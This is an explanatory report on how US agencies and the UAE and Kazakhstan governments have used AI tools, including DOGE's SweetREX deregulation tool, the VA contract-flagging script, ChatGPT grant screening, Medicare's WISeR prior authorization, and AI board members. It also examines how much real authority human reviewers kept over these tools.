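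Asking whether a statute requires a rule is a much stricter test than asking whether the rule is lawful. If a statute told HUD to keep subsidised homes safe but let it choose how often to inspect them, a rule requiring yearly inspections would be lawful even though the statute didn't require that interval. A tool that checks whether statutes require each rule will tend to mark such choices for deletion, although Congress gave the agency discretion so that it could make them.

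Some of the tool's criteria also called for policy judgements. One covered rules whose costs appeared to outweigh their public benefits, and another covered rules that impeded innovation or economic development. People who agree about what a statute means can still disagree about whether a rule meets either criterion. The tool was therefore recommending how the government should use its discretion, as well as checking whether it had stayed within the law.

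HUD staff could agree with a recommendation, disagree with it or exclude the section from the process, but the instructions described elimination as "the default case". Reviewers had to write about three or four sentences to justify keeping a rule that the tool recommended deleting, but only about one to justify deleting a rule that it recommended keeping. They did not have to write anything if they agreed with the tool's reasoning.

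Once staff had finished, the software could produce a marked-up copy of the regulation and draft the legal documents for repealing it. Later versions were to group public comments by argument, let staff select the relevant ones and email a draft of the final rule within minutes. According to the slides, the software would cut working time by 93%, and agency teams would make all the decisions.

According to DOGE's presentation, HUD used the tool on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates financial products, used it for "100% of deregulations". TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that three HUD employees confirmed the tool's recent use. One employee told the Post that it had made several errors and sometimes misread the law. The Independent's *DOGE plans to use AI to identify 50% of 200,000 federal regulations* (2025) reports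 that the White House and HUD called the work preliminary.

There is good evidence that HUD used SweetREX, but the tool's effect on housing law is unknown. In May 2026, FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* quoted a source familiar with the records who could not tell whether HUD had written or repealed any rule based on the tool's recommendations. This was also unclear from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. HUD's public inventory of AI uses omitted the tool, and HUD's press office did not answer FedScoop's questions.

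Democracy Forward announced in *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used* that it had sued HUD for more records. In July 2026 Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reported that HUD had withheld more than 100 documents about the project. HUD argued that AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" fell under an exemption that protects officials' internal discussions. Without those documents, outsiders can't fully examine the instructions behind the recommendations.

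### Gemini and the transport department's rules

The US Department of Transportation wanted AI to help write new regulations, whereas DOGE's tool started with existing ones. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, according to one staff member who attended.

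Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule, and that "We want good enough". The department oversees aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, so drafting rules to that standard could get people hurt.

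The demonstration was unconvincing. Gemini produced something that looked like a proposal, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Models have improved a great deal since then, and even at the time a better prompt might have fixed the problem. The presenter's attitude to the preamble, where an agency explains its reasons, is a more lasting concern. According to one employee, he called most of what goes into preambles "word salad".

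An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. ProPublica did not identify the rule, so readers could not compare the draft with what the agency eventually published. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. The evidence supports a serious plan and at least one draft, but it doesn't establish that Gemini now routinely writes the department's rules.

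Writing the first draft also accounts for only part of the delay. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) published a final rule on its own rulemaking, guidance and enforcement procedures, more than 11 months after it published the proposal in May 2025. Zerzan's 30 days would end before a proposal like that was published. A 20-minute draft would do little to shorten the months that followed unless the department also worked faster on the comments and the final text.

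### The duty to propose, listen and explain

Those months are partly due to the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules. An agency must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons for the final rule. The same duties apply when it repeals a rule. Courts can set aside a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence, as Ascher (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*.

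The AI tool SweetREX created a risk by drafting two documents for each repeal: an ordinary proposal and a "direct final rule", which skips the proposal stage. HUD's instructions reserved the faster route for uncontroversial changes, such as removing obsolete provisions. With both documents ready, choosing that route takes no extra drafting, so the lawyers' judgement about what counts as uncontroversial becomes more important.

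According to the slides, lawyers would need ten hours to analyse and answer more than 100,000 public comments without AI, and 12 minutes with it. Even ten hours is implausible, since it leaves about a third of a second per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that comment analysis often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to finish quickly.

Grouping comments makes sense when 40,000 people send the same letter. But an engineer might write the only comment pointing out that a proposed pipeline valve fails in extreme cold. If the software files it under "general safety concerns", the agency may never answer the point. Staff could reduce this risk by reading a random sample from each group and every comment the software found hard to classify. That would take much longer than 12 minutes, but far less time than reading every copy of the letter.

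Agencies have a duty to give reasons for their decisions, but a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any choice, including one that officials made on other grounds. Ascher argues that an agency must independently confirm that the model's reasoning is sound, and that proofreading the output isn't enough to meet its duties. He acknowledges that no court has tested this argument.

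Ascher overstates the case when he writes that the department's language models are "set to do the deciding". Its staff would still edit the drafts, and officials would have to approve them. His narrower argument is persuasive, though. An official who signs a rule requiring pipeline inspections every five years should be able to explain why the agency rejected inspections every three. The published reasons are hardly the agency's own if nobody there can explain the choice without asking the model again.

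A challenger would also need to know that a model wrote the draft. Ascher urges advocates to press the transport department to disclose its use of AI. The department could add a short note to the preamble identifying which parts a model drafted and who checked them, without revealing every internal discussion.

### Whether the first draft settles the result

In its slides, DOGE presented the tool as help with tedious work, and formally that was its only role. But reviewers who are responsible for every decision may not have time to make each one. Suppose four lawyers have a total of 600 hours a month to review ten drafts, or 60 hours for each. If the tool increased output fifteenfold, as DOGE claimed it would, the same lawyers would receive 150 drafts and have four hours for each.

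Four hours is enough time for a lawyer to correct citations and clarify sentences, but not to repeat the research and see whether a different rule would have been better. Most of the draft's choices will therefore go unchanged. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, when reviewers are overloaded, real authority shifts to whoever writes the proposal.

A draft also affects which options people consider. If it proposes inspecting pipelines every five years, reviewers will probably discuss whether five years is too long or too short. They are less likely to ask whether sensors could replace some inspections, unless someone suggests it. Whoever writes the first draft can therefore influence the result even if the reviewers read every word.

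Ministers and members of parliament rarely write legislation themselves. They have always relied on unelected people for first drafts, including civil servants, government lawyers and sometimes lobbyists. Politicians can still reject a draft or demand another version, and a court may later strike down the law. At HUD, an employee noticed that the AI tool had misread the law, so human review caught at least some mistakes.

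AI could even strengthen that check. A minister who once received a single draft from one department could ask for three, each making the best case for a different policy, and have another model look for weaknesses in all of them. She might then have more real choice than before. This is a good argument that AI drafting need not weaken human control, but it depends on officials using the time they save to compare options.

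In the US, by contrast, more drafts and fewer lawyers would leave less time for each rule. Zerzan described the aim as "flooding the zone", and by the time of ProPublica's report the transport department had had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. The comparison with traditional drafting is weakest here, because approval is worth much less when the people responsible for it can't keep up.

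The people who wrote SweetREX's instructions also influenced its drafts, not just the model, because they chose the criteria and made deletion the default. A civil servant who drafts one housing rule can put her own preferences into that rule, but these instructions applied the same preferences to 1,083 sections. Much of the influence that drafters traditionally held had passed to DOGE's staff. That weakens HUD's argument for keeping the prompts secret, since instructions for judging a thousand rules are more like a general policy than a private remark between colleagues.

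There is little direct evidence of how strong this influence is. The "automation bias" that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe is a general reason to expect officials to defer to software, but it doesn't show how often HUD's reviewers did so. No repeal is traceable to SweetREX, but this may be because reviewers stopped bad recommendations, because HUD abandoned the project, or because HUD repealed rules without mentioning the tool.

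An agency could test how much the default affects reviewers' decisions by randomly giving half of a set of rules a default of "keep" and the other half a default of "delete". It would require the same amount of justification for any change. If reviewers kept 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, the default would have determined the result for about 30 rules in every 100. Before releasing its system in 2027, the UAE could have some specialists draft an amendment unaided and compare their choices with those of colleagues who saw the system's version first.

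## AI ratings that settled contracts, grants and medical claims in the United States

DOGE's deregulation tool produced drafts that still had to get past agency lawyers, public comments and sometimes a court. Other AI tools in the US government, none of which has a title or an office, have rated individual files, and an official needs to send only a letter to cancel a contract or grant based on such a rating. In 2025 DOGE staff used language models to sort contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and grants for the humanities. Since January 2026 private companies have used AI to screen treatment requests for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people.

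### The veterans' contract script

In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. VA, which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, counted 76,000 contracts. DOGE sent it Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government. He started on 17 March and used AI to help write a script, finishing the first version the next day. The script applied the label "MUNCHABLE" to contracts that VA could supposedly do without.

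ProPublica obtained the code and the prompts. The script sent each contract to an older OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to decide whether VA could drop it. Each time, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which contained little more than a summary. Other OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use one that VA had already contracted for.

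The prompt's main instruction was to mark anything that didn't directly support patient care. It also covered work that VA employees could do themselves, "soft services" and programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but it left DEI and "core medical/benefits" undefined. It didn't explain how VA works or which contracts federal law requires. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the opening lines, which told the model to spare computer infrastructure that directly supports care. The model still marked internet service for VA offices, on the grounds that connectivity was several layers removed from clinical work and that staff could probably provide it.

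In another case the model found nothing to enter in any field and marked the contract anyway, on the assumption that it covered administrative support. It was actually for maintaining the ceiling lifts that employees use to move patients safely. Missing information therefore counted against a contract. Lavingia and his colleagues had refined the prompt after earlier runs, but ProPublica found that the clarifications responding to past errors all dealt with contracts the model had failed to mark, not ones it had marked wrongly.

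The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of about $37.4 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases, so the script didn't need a language model to find them. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors. A 2026 model could read every contract in full and would misread far fewer numbers, but it would still have to guess whether internet service counts as patient care.

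The script marked more than 2,000 contracts, which Lavingia put at the top of a list he gave to VA employees. He told ProPublica that no contract ended without human review, adding, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. He also said VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

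Many VA employees, however, said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. Those limits applied to earlier DOGE lists, so they don't establish how VA treated this one. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

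By June 2025 the VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica had found at least two dozen of them on the script's list. One covered maintenance of a gene sequencing device for cancer research, and another paid for tools to measure and improve nursing care.

These numbers don't show whether the script strongly influenced the cancellations or had almost no effect. If every cancelled contract had come from the list, VA would have cancelled just under 30% of the contracts the script marked. If officials had picked 600 of the 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been on a list of 2,000. The two dozen cancelled contracts known to be on the list are not far above that, but the true number could be higher because VA had not given Congress the details of what it cancelled.

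### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in history, literature and related fields, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. DOGE's method for choosing them became public because grantees sued. In March 2026 the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) and two other scholarly associations filed internal documents, along with depositions from two members of the DOGE team and two NEH officials.

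According to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, the main exhibits showed that Justin Fox of DOGE submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a reply of less than 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and gave a brief explanation. Fox also made a "Detection List" of keywords, including "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", to find what he called the "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

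The words "at all" meant that even a weak connection to diversity counted. A dictionary of a tribal language has such a connection, even if its compilers have never run a diversity programme and have no opinion about them. ChatGPT could hardly distinguish that connection from an actual diversity programme in an explanation of about 20 words. It also had to supply its own definition of DEI because DOGE never gave it one, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. A better model would have removed many of the mistakes at the VA, but here it would mostly have answered the same bad question more consistently.

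Formally, the NEH cancelled the grants. Its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, sent the letters to the recipients, the Free Speech Center reports. But on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in New York ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, and that its method of choosing which ones to cancel violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that she ordered the NEH to reinstate the grants and barred the government from spending the money on anything else.

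The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" in a passage quoted by PBS. Higher courts can revisit this trial court decision, but a contrary rule would let an agency avoid constitutional limits by having a chatbot do the classifying.

ChatGPT's role in the terminations is less certain than the ruling's publicity suggests. The NEH terminated more than 1,400 grants, but the spreadsheet listed 1,162, so at least 238 of the terminated grants were not in it. Fox's keywords may account for some of those. It is also unclear how many grants rated "Yes" were kept because someone at DOGE or the NEH disagreed with the rating.

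### How a Medicare request goes through WISeR

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model has affected the public for longer and much more widely than either DOGE project. The "model" is a trial of a new payment system, not an AI model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started it on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it through 2031.

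Original Medicare, the part run directly by the government, had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient, a step called prior authorization. WISeR introduced it for 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. They include knee arthroscopy for arthritis, electrical nerve stimulators, steroid injections in the spine and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS left out emergency care and any service that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed.

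One company handles the requests in each state. As CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains, a surgeon who wants to operate on an arthritic knee sends the company her patient's records and the reason for the operation. The company uses software to help check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules, and normally has three days to reply. CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but a refusal must go through a licensed clinician with relevant expertise. The surgeon can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to discuss the case with a clinician. If she operates without submitting a request, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

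This division of work resembles the first years of Estonia's automated unemployment benefits, when a program granted claims and officials handled refusals. The division protects patients only to the extent that the clinician judges the case independently. A clinician who reads the software's finding before the records may notice mainly what the software found.

Regional contractors still pay or deny the claims, but the company's answer now binds them. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the change "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. It held that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. The health department (HHS), CMS's parent, argued that its notice was only guidance and changed no rule on what Medicare covers. GAO answered that a new decision-maker with new methods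 and different pay could change the outcome of a claim even under the same coverage rules.

The right of appeal also has a gap, because it covers only denied claims, and a claim exists only after treatment. A patient whose surgeon operates despite a refusal can appeal but risks a large bill. If the surgeon cancels, the patient has no denied claim to appeal and has to hope that a resubmission succeeds.

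### What the companies earn from a refusal

CMS pays each company a percentage of the savings from its reviews. GAO notes that the calculation starts from requests "that did not result in a paid claim". CMS pays the regional contractors the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

CMS argues that other rules discourage wrong refusals. The companies bear the cost of resubmissions, receive only one payment per patient and earn nothing from a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. CMS audits their decisions, pays them less if they are inaccurate and can remove a company that is often wrong.

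A poor quality score lowers a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF sued CMS for its records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026.

In a hypothetical example, a company that earns 10% of savings refuses 100 treatments worth $5,000 each and earns $50,000. If 20 of those refusals were wrong, nobody appealed, and CMS applied the full 10% reduction, the company would keep $45,000. Approving the 20 would have left it with $40,000 and a perfect score. The reduction alone therefore wouldn't make accurate decisions more profitable than wrongful refusals. Losing the contract would cost the company much more, so the main deterrent is the chance that auditors find the errors and CMS acts on them.

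### Refusals and delays in 2026

CMS has not published approval and refusal rates for the whole programme. In a letter that Representative DelBene's office (2026) released in June 2026, lawmakers complained about the lack of comprehensive data. Humata Health in Oklahoma and Cohere Health in Texas referred Think Global Health's question about the rates to CMS.

The partial figures differ greatly between states. EFF's records show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the one covering Washington, refused more than it approved. In Texas, Cohere approved 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Private Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024.

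The 92% is a poor benchmark because those plans review many kinds of care, while WISeR targets services that CMS thinks doctors overuse. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre behind the programme, said he expected some variation from those plans, particularly at the start. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what documents to send. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between Texas and Washington, because the programme started on the same day in both states.

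Delays are easier to document. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company and state | What CMS found | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
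| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusal | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. The University of Washington's medical system told Senator Cantwell's office that approvals took 15 to 20 days in April, up from one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones before WISeR. A respondent to a feedback form in Ohio described three patients crying in pain while they waited for approval of a spinal procedure. Hanson points out that the CMS letters don't establish whether anyone lost necessary care. The letters do show that the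 agency noticed problems within weeks and demanded corrections.

Much of the delay had little to do with an AI system's judgement. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Doctors in Ohio still reported waiting for weeks, so treatment could be delayed even when every request was supposed to be approved.

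*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the best evidence of the programme's overall effect, a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the journal JAMA. They compared the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the programme hardly changed. The data included patients who were not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

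WISeR therefore changed what treatment people received. The study doesn't separate useless operations from useful ones, and it can't isolate AI's effect. Some doctors may have stopped proposing a treatment to avoid the paperwork, which would have happened with human reviewers too.

Congress has so far let WISeR continue. In July 2026 the Senate rejected an attempt to repeal it in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-controlled House committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026. CMS has said it may add services and regions, and a 2025 planning document considered cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances.

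### How often people overruled the ratings

A tool's effective authority depends on the cases where people would have decided differently without it. Even simpler data on how often people rejected these tools' output is mostly missing.

| Output | Who could reject it | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| "Munchable" contract | VA employees | Unknown. At least 1,400 of the 2,000 or more had not been cancelled by June 2025, but some may have been awaiting a decision |
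| "Yes" on a grant | DOGE staff and the NEH's acting chairman | Unknown. A court later reversed the terminations |
| Software's finding against a treatment | The company's clinician | Unknown |
| Company's refusal of a treatment | The contractor that pays Medicare claims | Never, under the programme's rules, unless the company reverses itself or an appeal succeeds |

VA seems not to have acted on most of the script's recommendations, at least at first. This is some evidence that its reviewers used their own judgement, although a department with limited time may also have begun with the easiest cancellations. Human control looks weaker in the NEH case, because the official who signed the letters had little part in choosing which grants to end. But power mainly shifted from the NEH to DOGE, whose staff wrote the question for ChatGPT, read the answers to help find grants they already wanted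 to end, and directed the cuts.

WISeR has the most careful safeguards on paper and probably the greatest effect on outcomes. Before 2026, manual review reached fewer than 1% of Medicare claims, so the old system would have paid for most of the treatments that the companies now refuse. The contractor must accept the company's answer. It is unknown how much of that authority rests with the software and how much with the companies' clinicians.

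If the 84% in the Texas figures includes the 62%, then 38 of every 100 requests failed at first and 22 of those later succeeded. That 58% reversal rate would be impressive if clinicians were correcting the software, but much less so if doctors were just sending missing pages. CMS could show which was happening by publishing three numbers for each company: the requests that the software recommended refusing, the ones that clinicians approved anyway, and the refusals that the company reversed after receiving new documents.

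### Memorandum M-25-21 and the April 2026 deadline

On 3 April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget set a federal policy for tools like these in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum classes an AI use as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. A use can qualify even if a human makes the final decision. The definition excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover Estonia's automated refusals of unemployment benefit.

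Agencies had 365 days to apply seven practices to their high-impact uses or safely stop them:

| Required practice | What it could mean for screening treatment requests |
|---|---|
| Test before use | Run the software on old requests whose correct answers are known |
| Assess the impact | Record the benefits, the quality of the data and the risks, and have someone outside the project review them |
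| Monitor | Look for a rise in wrong refusals after an update |
| Train operators | Teach reviewers where the software tends to fail |
| Keep human oversight | Give a clinician the power and the time to overrule it |
| Offer a remedy | Provide a prompt human review and, where appropriate, an appeal |
| Take feedback | Let doctors and patients report problems, and use the reports |

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and the people affected can opt out where possible.

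Compliance was mixed when the deadline passed in April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA said it had complied and completed the required entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, after withdrawing four others from deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact use was properly protected, although its own inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency was still working on its one deployed use.

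Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying their AI uses. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which is reasonable if employees only draft text with it. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither published updated inventories nor answered FedScoop. Some may have complied without announcing it, but the policy also requires agencies to report publicly on their waivers and on any decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

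HHS matters most here because it includes CMS. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* found that the department had classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59% at VA. WISeR was not one of the two, even though the memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for allocating care under public insurance or controlling health insurance costs. The memorandum also covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf.

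CMS could argue that every refusal is based on a clinician's judgment rather than the software's output. That argument depends on how often clinicians disagree with the software, which CMS has not disclosed, and it doesn't cover automatic approvals. The exemption for pilots also fits WISeR poorly, because the program covers six states for six years and GAO found that doctors' participation was largely involuntary. Innovaccer warned about untested software, which is the kind of problem the first of the seven practices is meant to catch. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it classifies its systems.

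The deadline came too late for the DOGE projects. Lavingia wrote his script two weeks before the memorandum appeared, and the NEH cancelled its grants the same month the memorandum was published. An agency can now rate all its contracts or grants in a few days, so a policy that gives it a year to add safeguards will miss most one-off uses. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public. The humanities grantees had to rely on the Constitution, and it took them 13 months to get a ruling.

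## AI systems with a seat in a cabinet or on a state board

The UAE and Kazakhstan have announced AI systems with seats in decision-making bodies, which the AI tools that rated contracts and grants in the United States did not have. In the UAE, a national AI system was due to become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. In Kazakhstan, a system called SKAI has been on the board of the sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, since September 2025, and the fund says SKAI has a vote. On paper, this gives SKAI more authority than Diella received with the title of minister in Albania.

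### What a seat gives a human member

Kazakhstan's *On joint stock companies*, the law governing company boards, sets out the rights that usually come with a seat. A director normally receives the papers at least seven days before a meeting, can take part in the discussion, and has one vote. A director can also ask the chairman to call a meeting on an agenda the director proposes, and can go to the company's executives if the chairman refuses.

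In return for her rights, a director must use independent judgement and can't delegate her functions. The company can sue her over a loss if she acted in bad faith, but she is generally exempt if she voted against the decision. Minutes of in-person meetings record how each director voted, so a court can establish who supported each decision. Cabinet ministers usually have similar rights, but they answer to a parliament, a president or a ruler instead of shareholders.

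| What a seat gives | Human director in Kazakhstan | SKAI | AI advisers in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Normally seven days before a meeting | Board documents since 2008 and other material | Policies, legislation and strategies |
| Voice | Yes | Yes. It reported figures at its first meeting | Yes, through recommendations |
| Vote | One | One, according to the fund | None |
| Legal responsibility | Yes | None of its own | None of their own |
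| Power over the agenda | Can request a meeting and propose its agenda | No known use | No known power |

### One adviser or two in the UAE

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister, announced the first system in June 2025. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) quotes him as saying that the National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It was meant to support their decisions and provide immediate analysis. Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reports that the plan followed successful trials with the Cabinet.

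The number of boards that have used the system is unclear. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of all these boards. But the wording closely follows the original announcement, so it is weak evidence of what happens at meetings.

On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the launch of a Cabinet AI Adviser. Al Amir reports that it has 32 specialised AI assistants that analyse policies, legislation, strategies and government systems. They estimate the effects of a proposal, look at how other countries handle the same problem and make recommendations. The system is also meant to work with ministers around the clock to follow up on Cabinet decisions.

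The new adviser may be a second system or a new version of the first. The different names suggest a second system, and the Cabinet would hardly need to approve a September launch for a system that had been advising it since January. But the adviser does much the same job that the earlier system was supposed to do, which suggests a new version. Al Amir's account of the launch doesn't mention the earlier system.

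The council that the first system was due to join is now called the AI and Development Council. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council* explains that the council reviews proposals from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the Cabinet. A proposal could therefore receive AI advice at the council and again in the Cabinet, and the Regulatory Intelligence Office's system might have drafted it.

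None of these announcements includes any of the advice or names a decision that changed because of it. Formally, an advisory member can only recommend, and the UAE's new decree-law bars AI systems from exercising federal bodies' discretionary powers.

### How SKAI joined the board

Kazakhstan's government elected SKAI, an AI system, to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that controls the country's national companies, on 26 September 2025. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs its board. The fund presented SKAI to the president the following week. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) called SKAI a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights".

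SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio. Its material includes regulations, the fund's internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) says that the fund uploaded the board's documents and trained SKAI "accordingly". This could mean that developers retrained the model on the documents, or that SKAI looks them up when needed, as Bürokratt does with official guidance.

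The legal basis for SKAI's vote is weak. When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund cited a provision in Kazakhstan's *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2012) under which the government elects the board's members. Ospanov (2025), a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that this provision covers who elects directors but doesn't change who can be one. When SKAI joined, company law allowed only individuals to be directors, and that law applies to the fund unless the fund's own law provides otherwise. Ospanov adds that the fund's reading could let the government elect a company to the board, which company law doesn't permit.

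Parliament has since changed the fund's law without clearly fixing the problem. A new sentence requires the board to use a "local" AI system in its work, but it doesn't make the system a member or give it a vote. The sentence appears to come from a January 2026 amendment that took effect about six months later. Kazakhstan's 2025 AI law defines a local system as one that trains and runs on its owner's or operator's infrastructure without a connection to public networks.

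### A vote without a public record

The board had six human members when SKAI joined and now has seven, plus SKAI. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) announced a board of "eight people", which was correct only if SKAI was counted. The fund, Samruk-Kazyna, introduced SKAI as an independent member, but its *Board of Directors* now lists four independent directors, all human, and describes SKAI simply as a member.

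SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings between its election and the end of 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The annual report doesn't record how it voted at any of them. At the first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75%, to 721 billion tenge. The official account of that meeting describes no vote by SKAI. It also compares 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025 to 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The figure of 414 looks like a misprint, since each producer would normally have at least one contract, but it is unclear whether SKAI or a press officer made the mistake.

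In 2025 the board held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee vote, in which directors return ballots without meeting. The other five were in person, so at least one of SKAI's six meetings must have used ballots. Ospanov asks who would sign a ballot for SKAI. If an employee did, a court might treat it as a director delegating functions to another person, which the law forbids.

### When one vote changes the result

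On a board of nine that decides by simple majority, an AI member's vote changes the result only when the other eight split four to four. If five or more of them support a motion, it passes however the AI votes, and if three or fewer do, it fails.

If each of the eight members were equally likely to vote for or against, independently of the others, they would tie about 27% of the time. Real boards rarely divide like that, because managers tend to bring proposals they expect to pass. If each member had a 90% chance of voting in favour, they would tie less than 0.5% of the time.

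Samruk-Kazyna's board works slightly differently because it has eight members, seven people and SKAI. If all eight take part, a motion needs five votes. A motion that the people support by four to three would pass without SKAI on the board, but fails on a tie if SKAI votes against it. SKAI can't push through a motion that most of the people oppose, because its vote would at best produce a tie.

SKAI's vote could change the outcome if the fund's charter gives the chairman a casting vote in a tie, as the law allows. If the prime minister, who chairs the board, were on the losing side with two others, SKAI's support would produce a tie, which he could then settle in his own favour. The extra vote would be most valuable to him, and his government chose the board's members.

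### Why advice can be worth more than a vote

An adviser without a vote can have more power than a voting member if enough voting members follow its advice. Suppose SKAI had a vote on a board of nine, and two other members always voted the same way it did. SKAI would then control three votes, and its choice would decide the result whenever two, three or four of the remaining six members supported the motion. That is much more common than an exact tie among the other eight members, which is when a single vote would decide the result.

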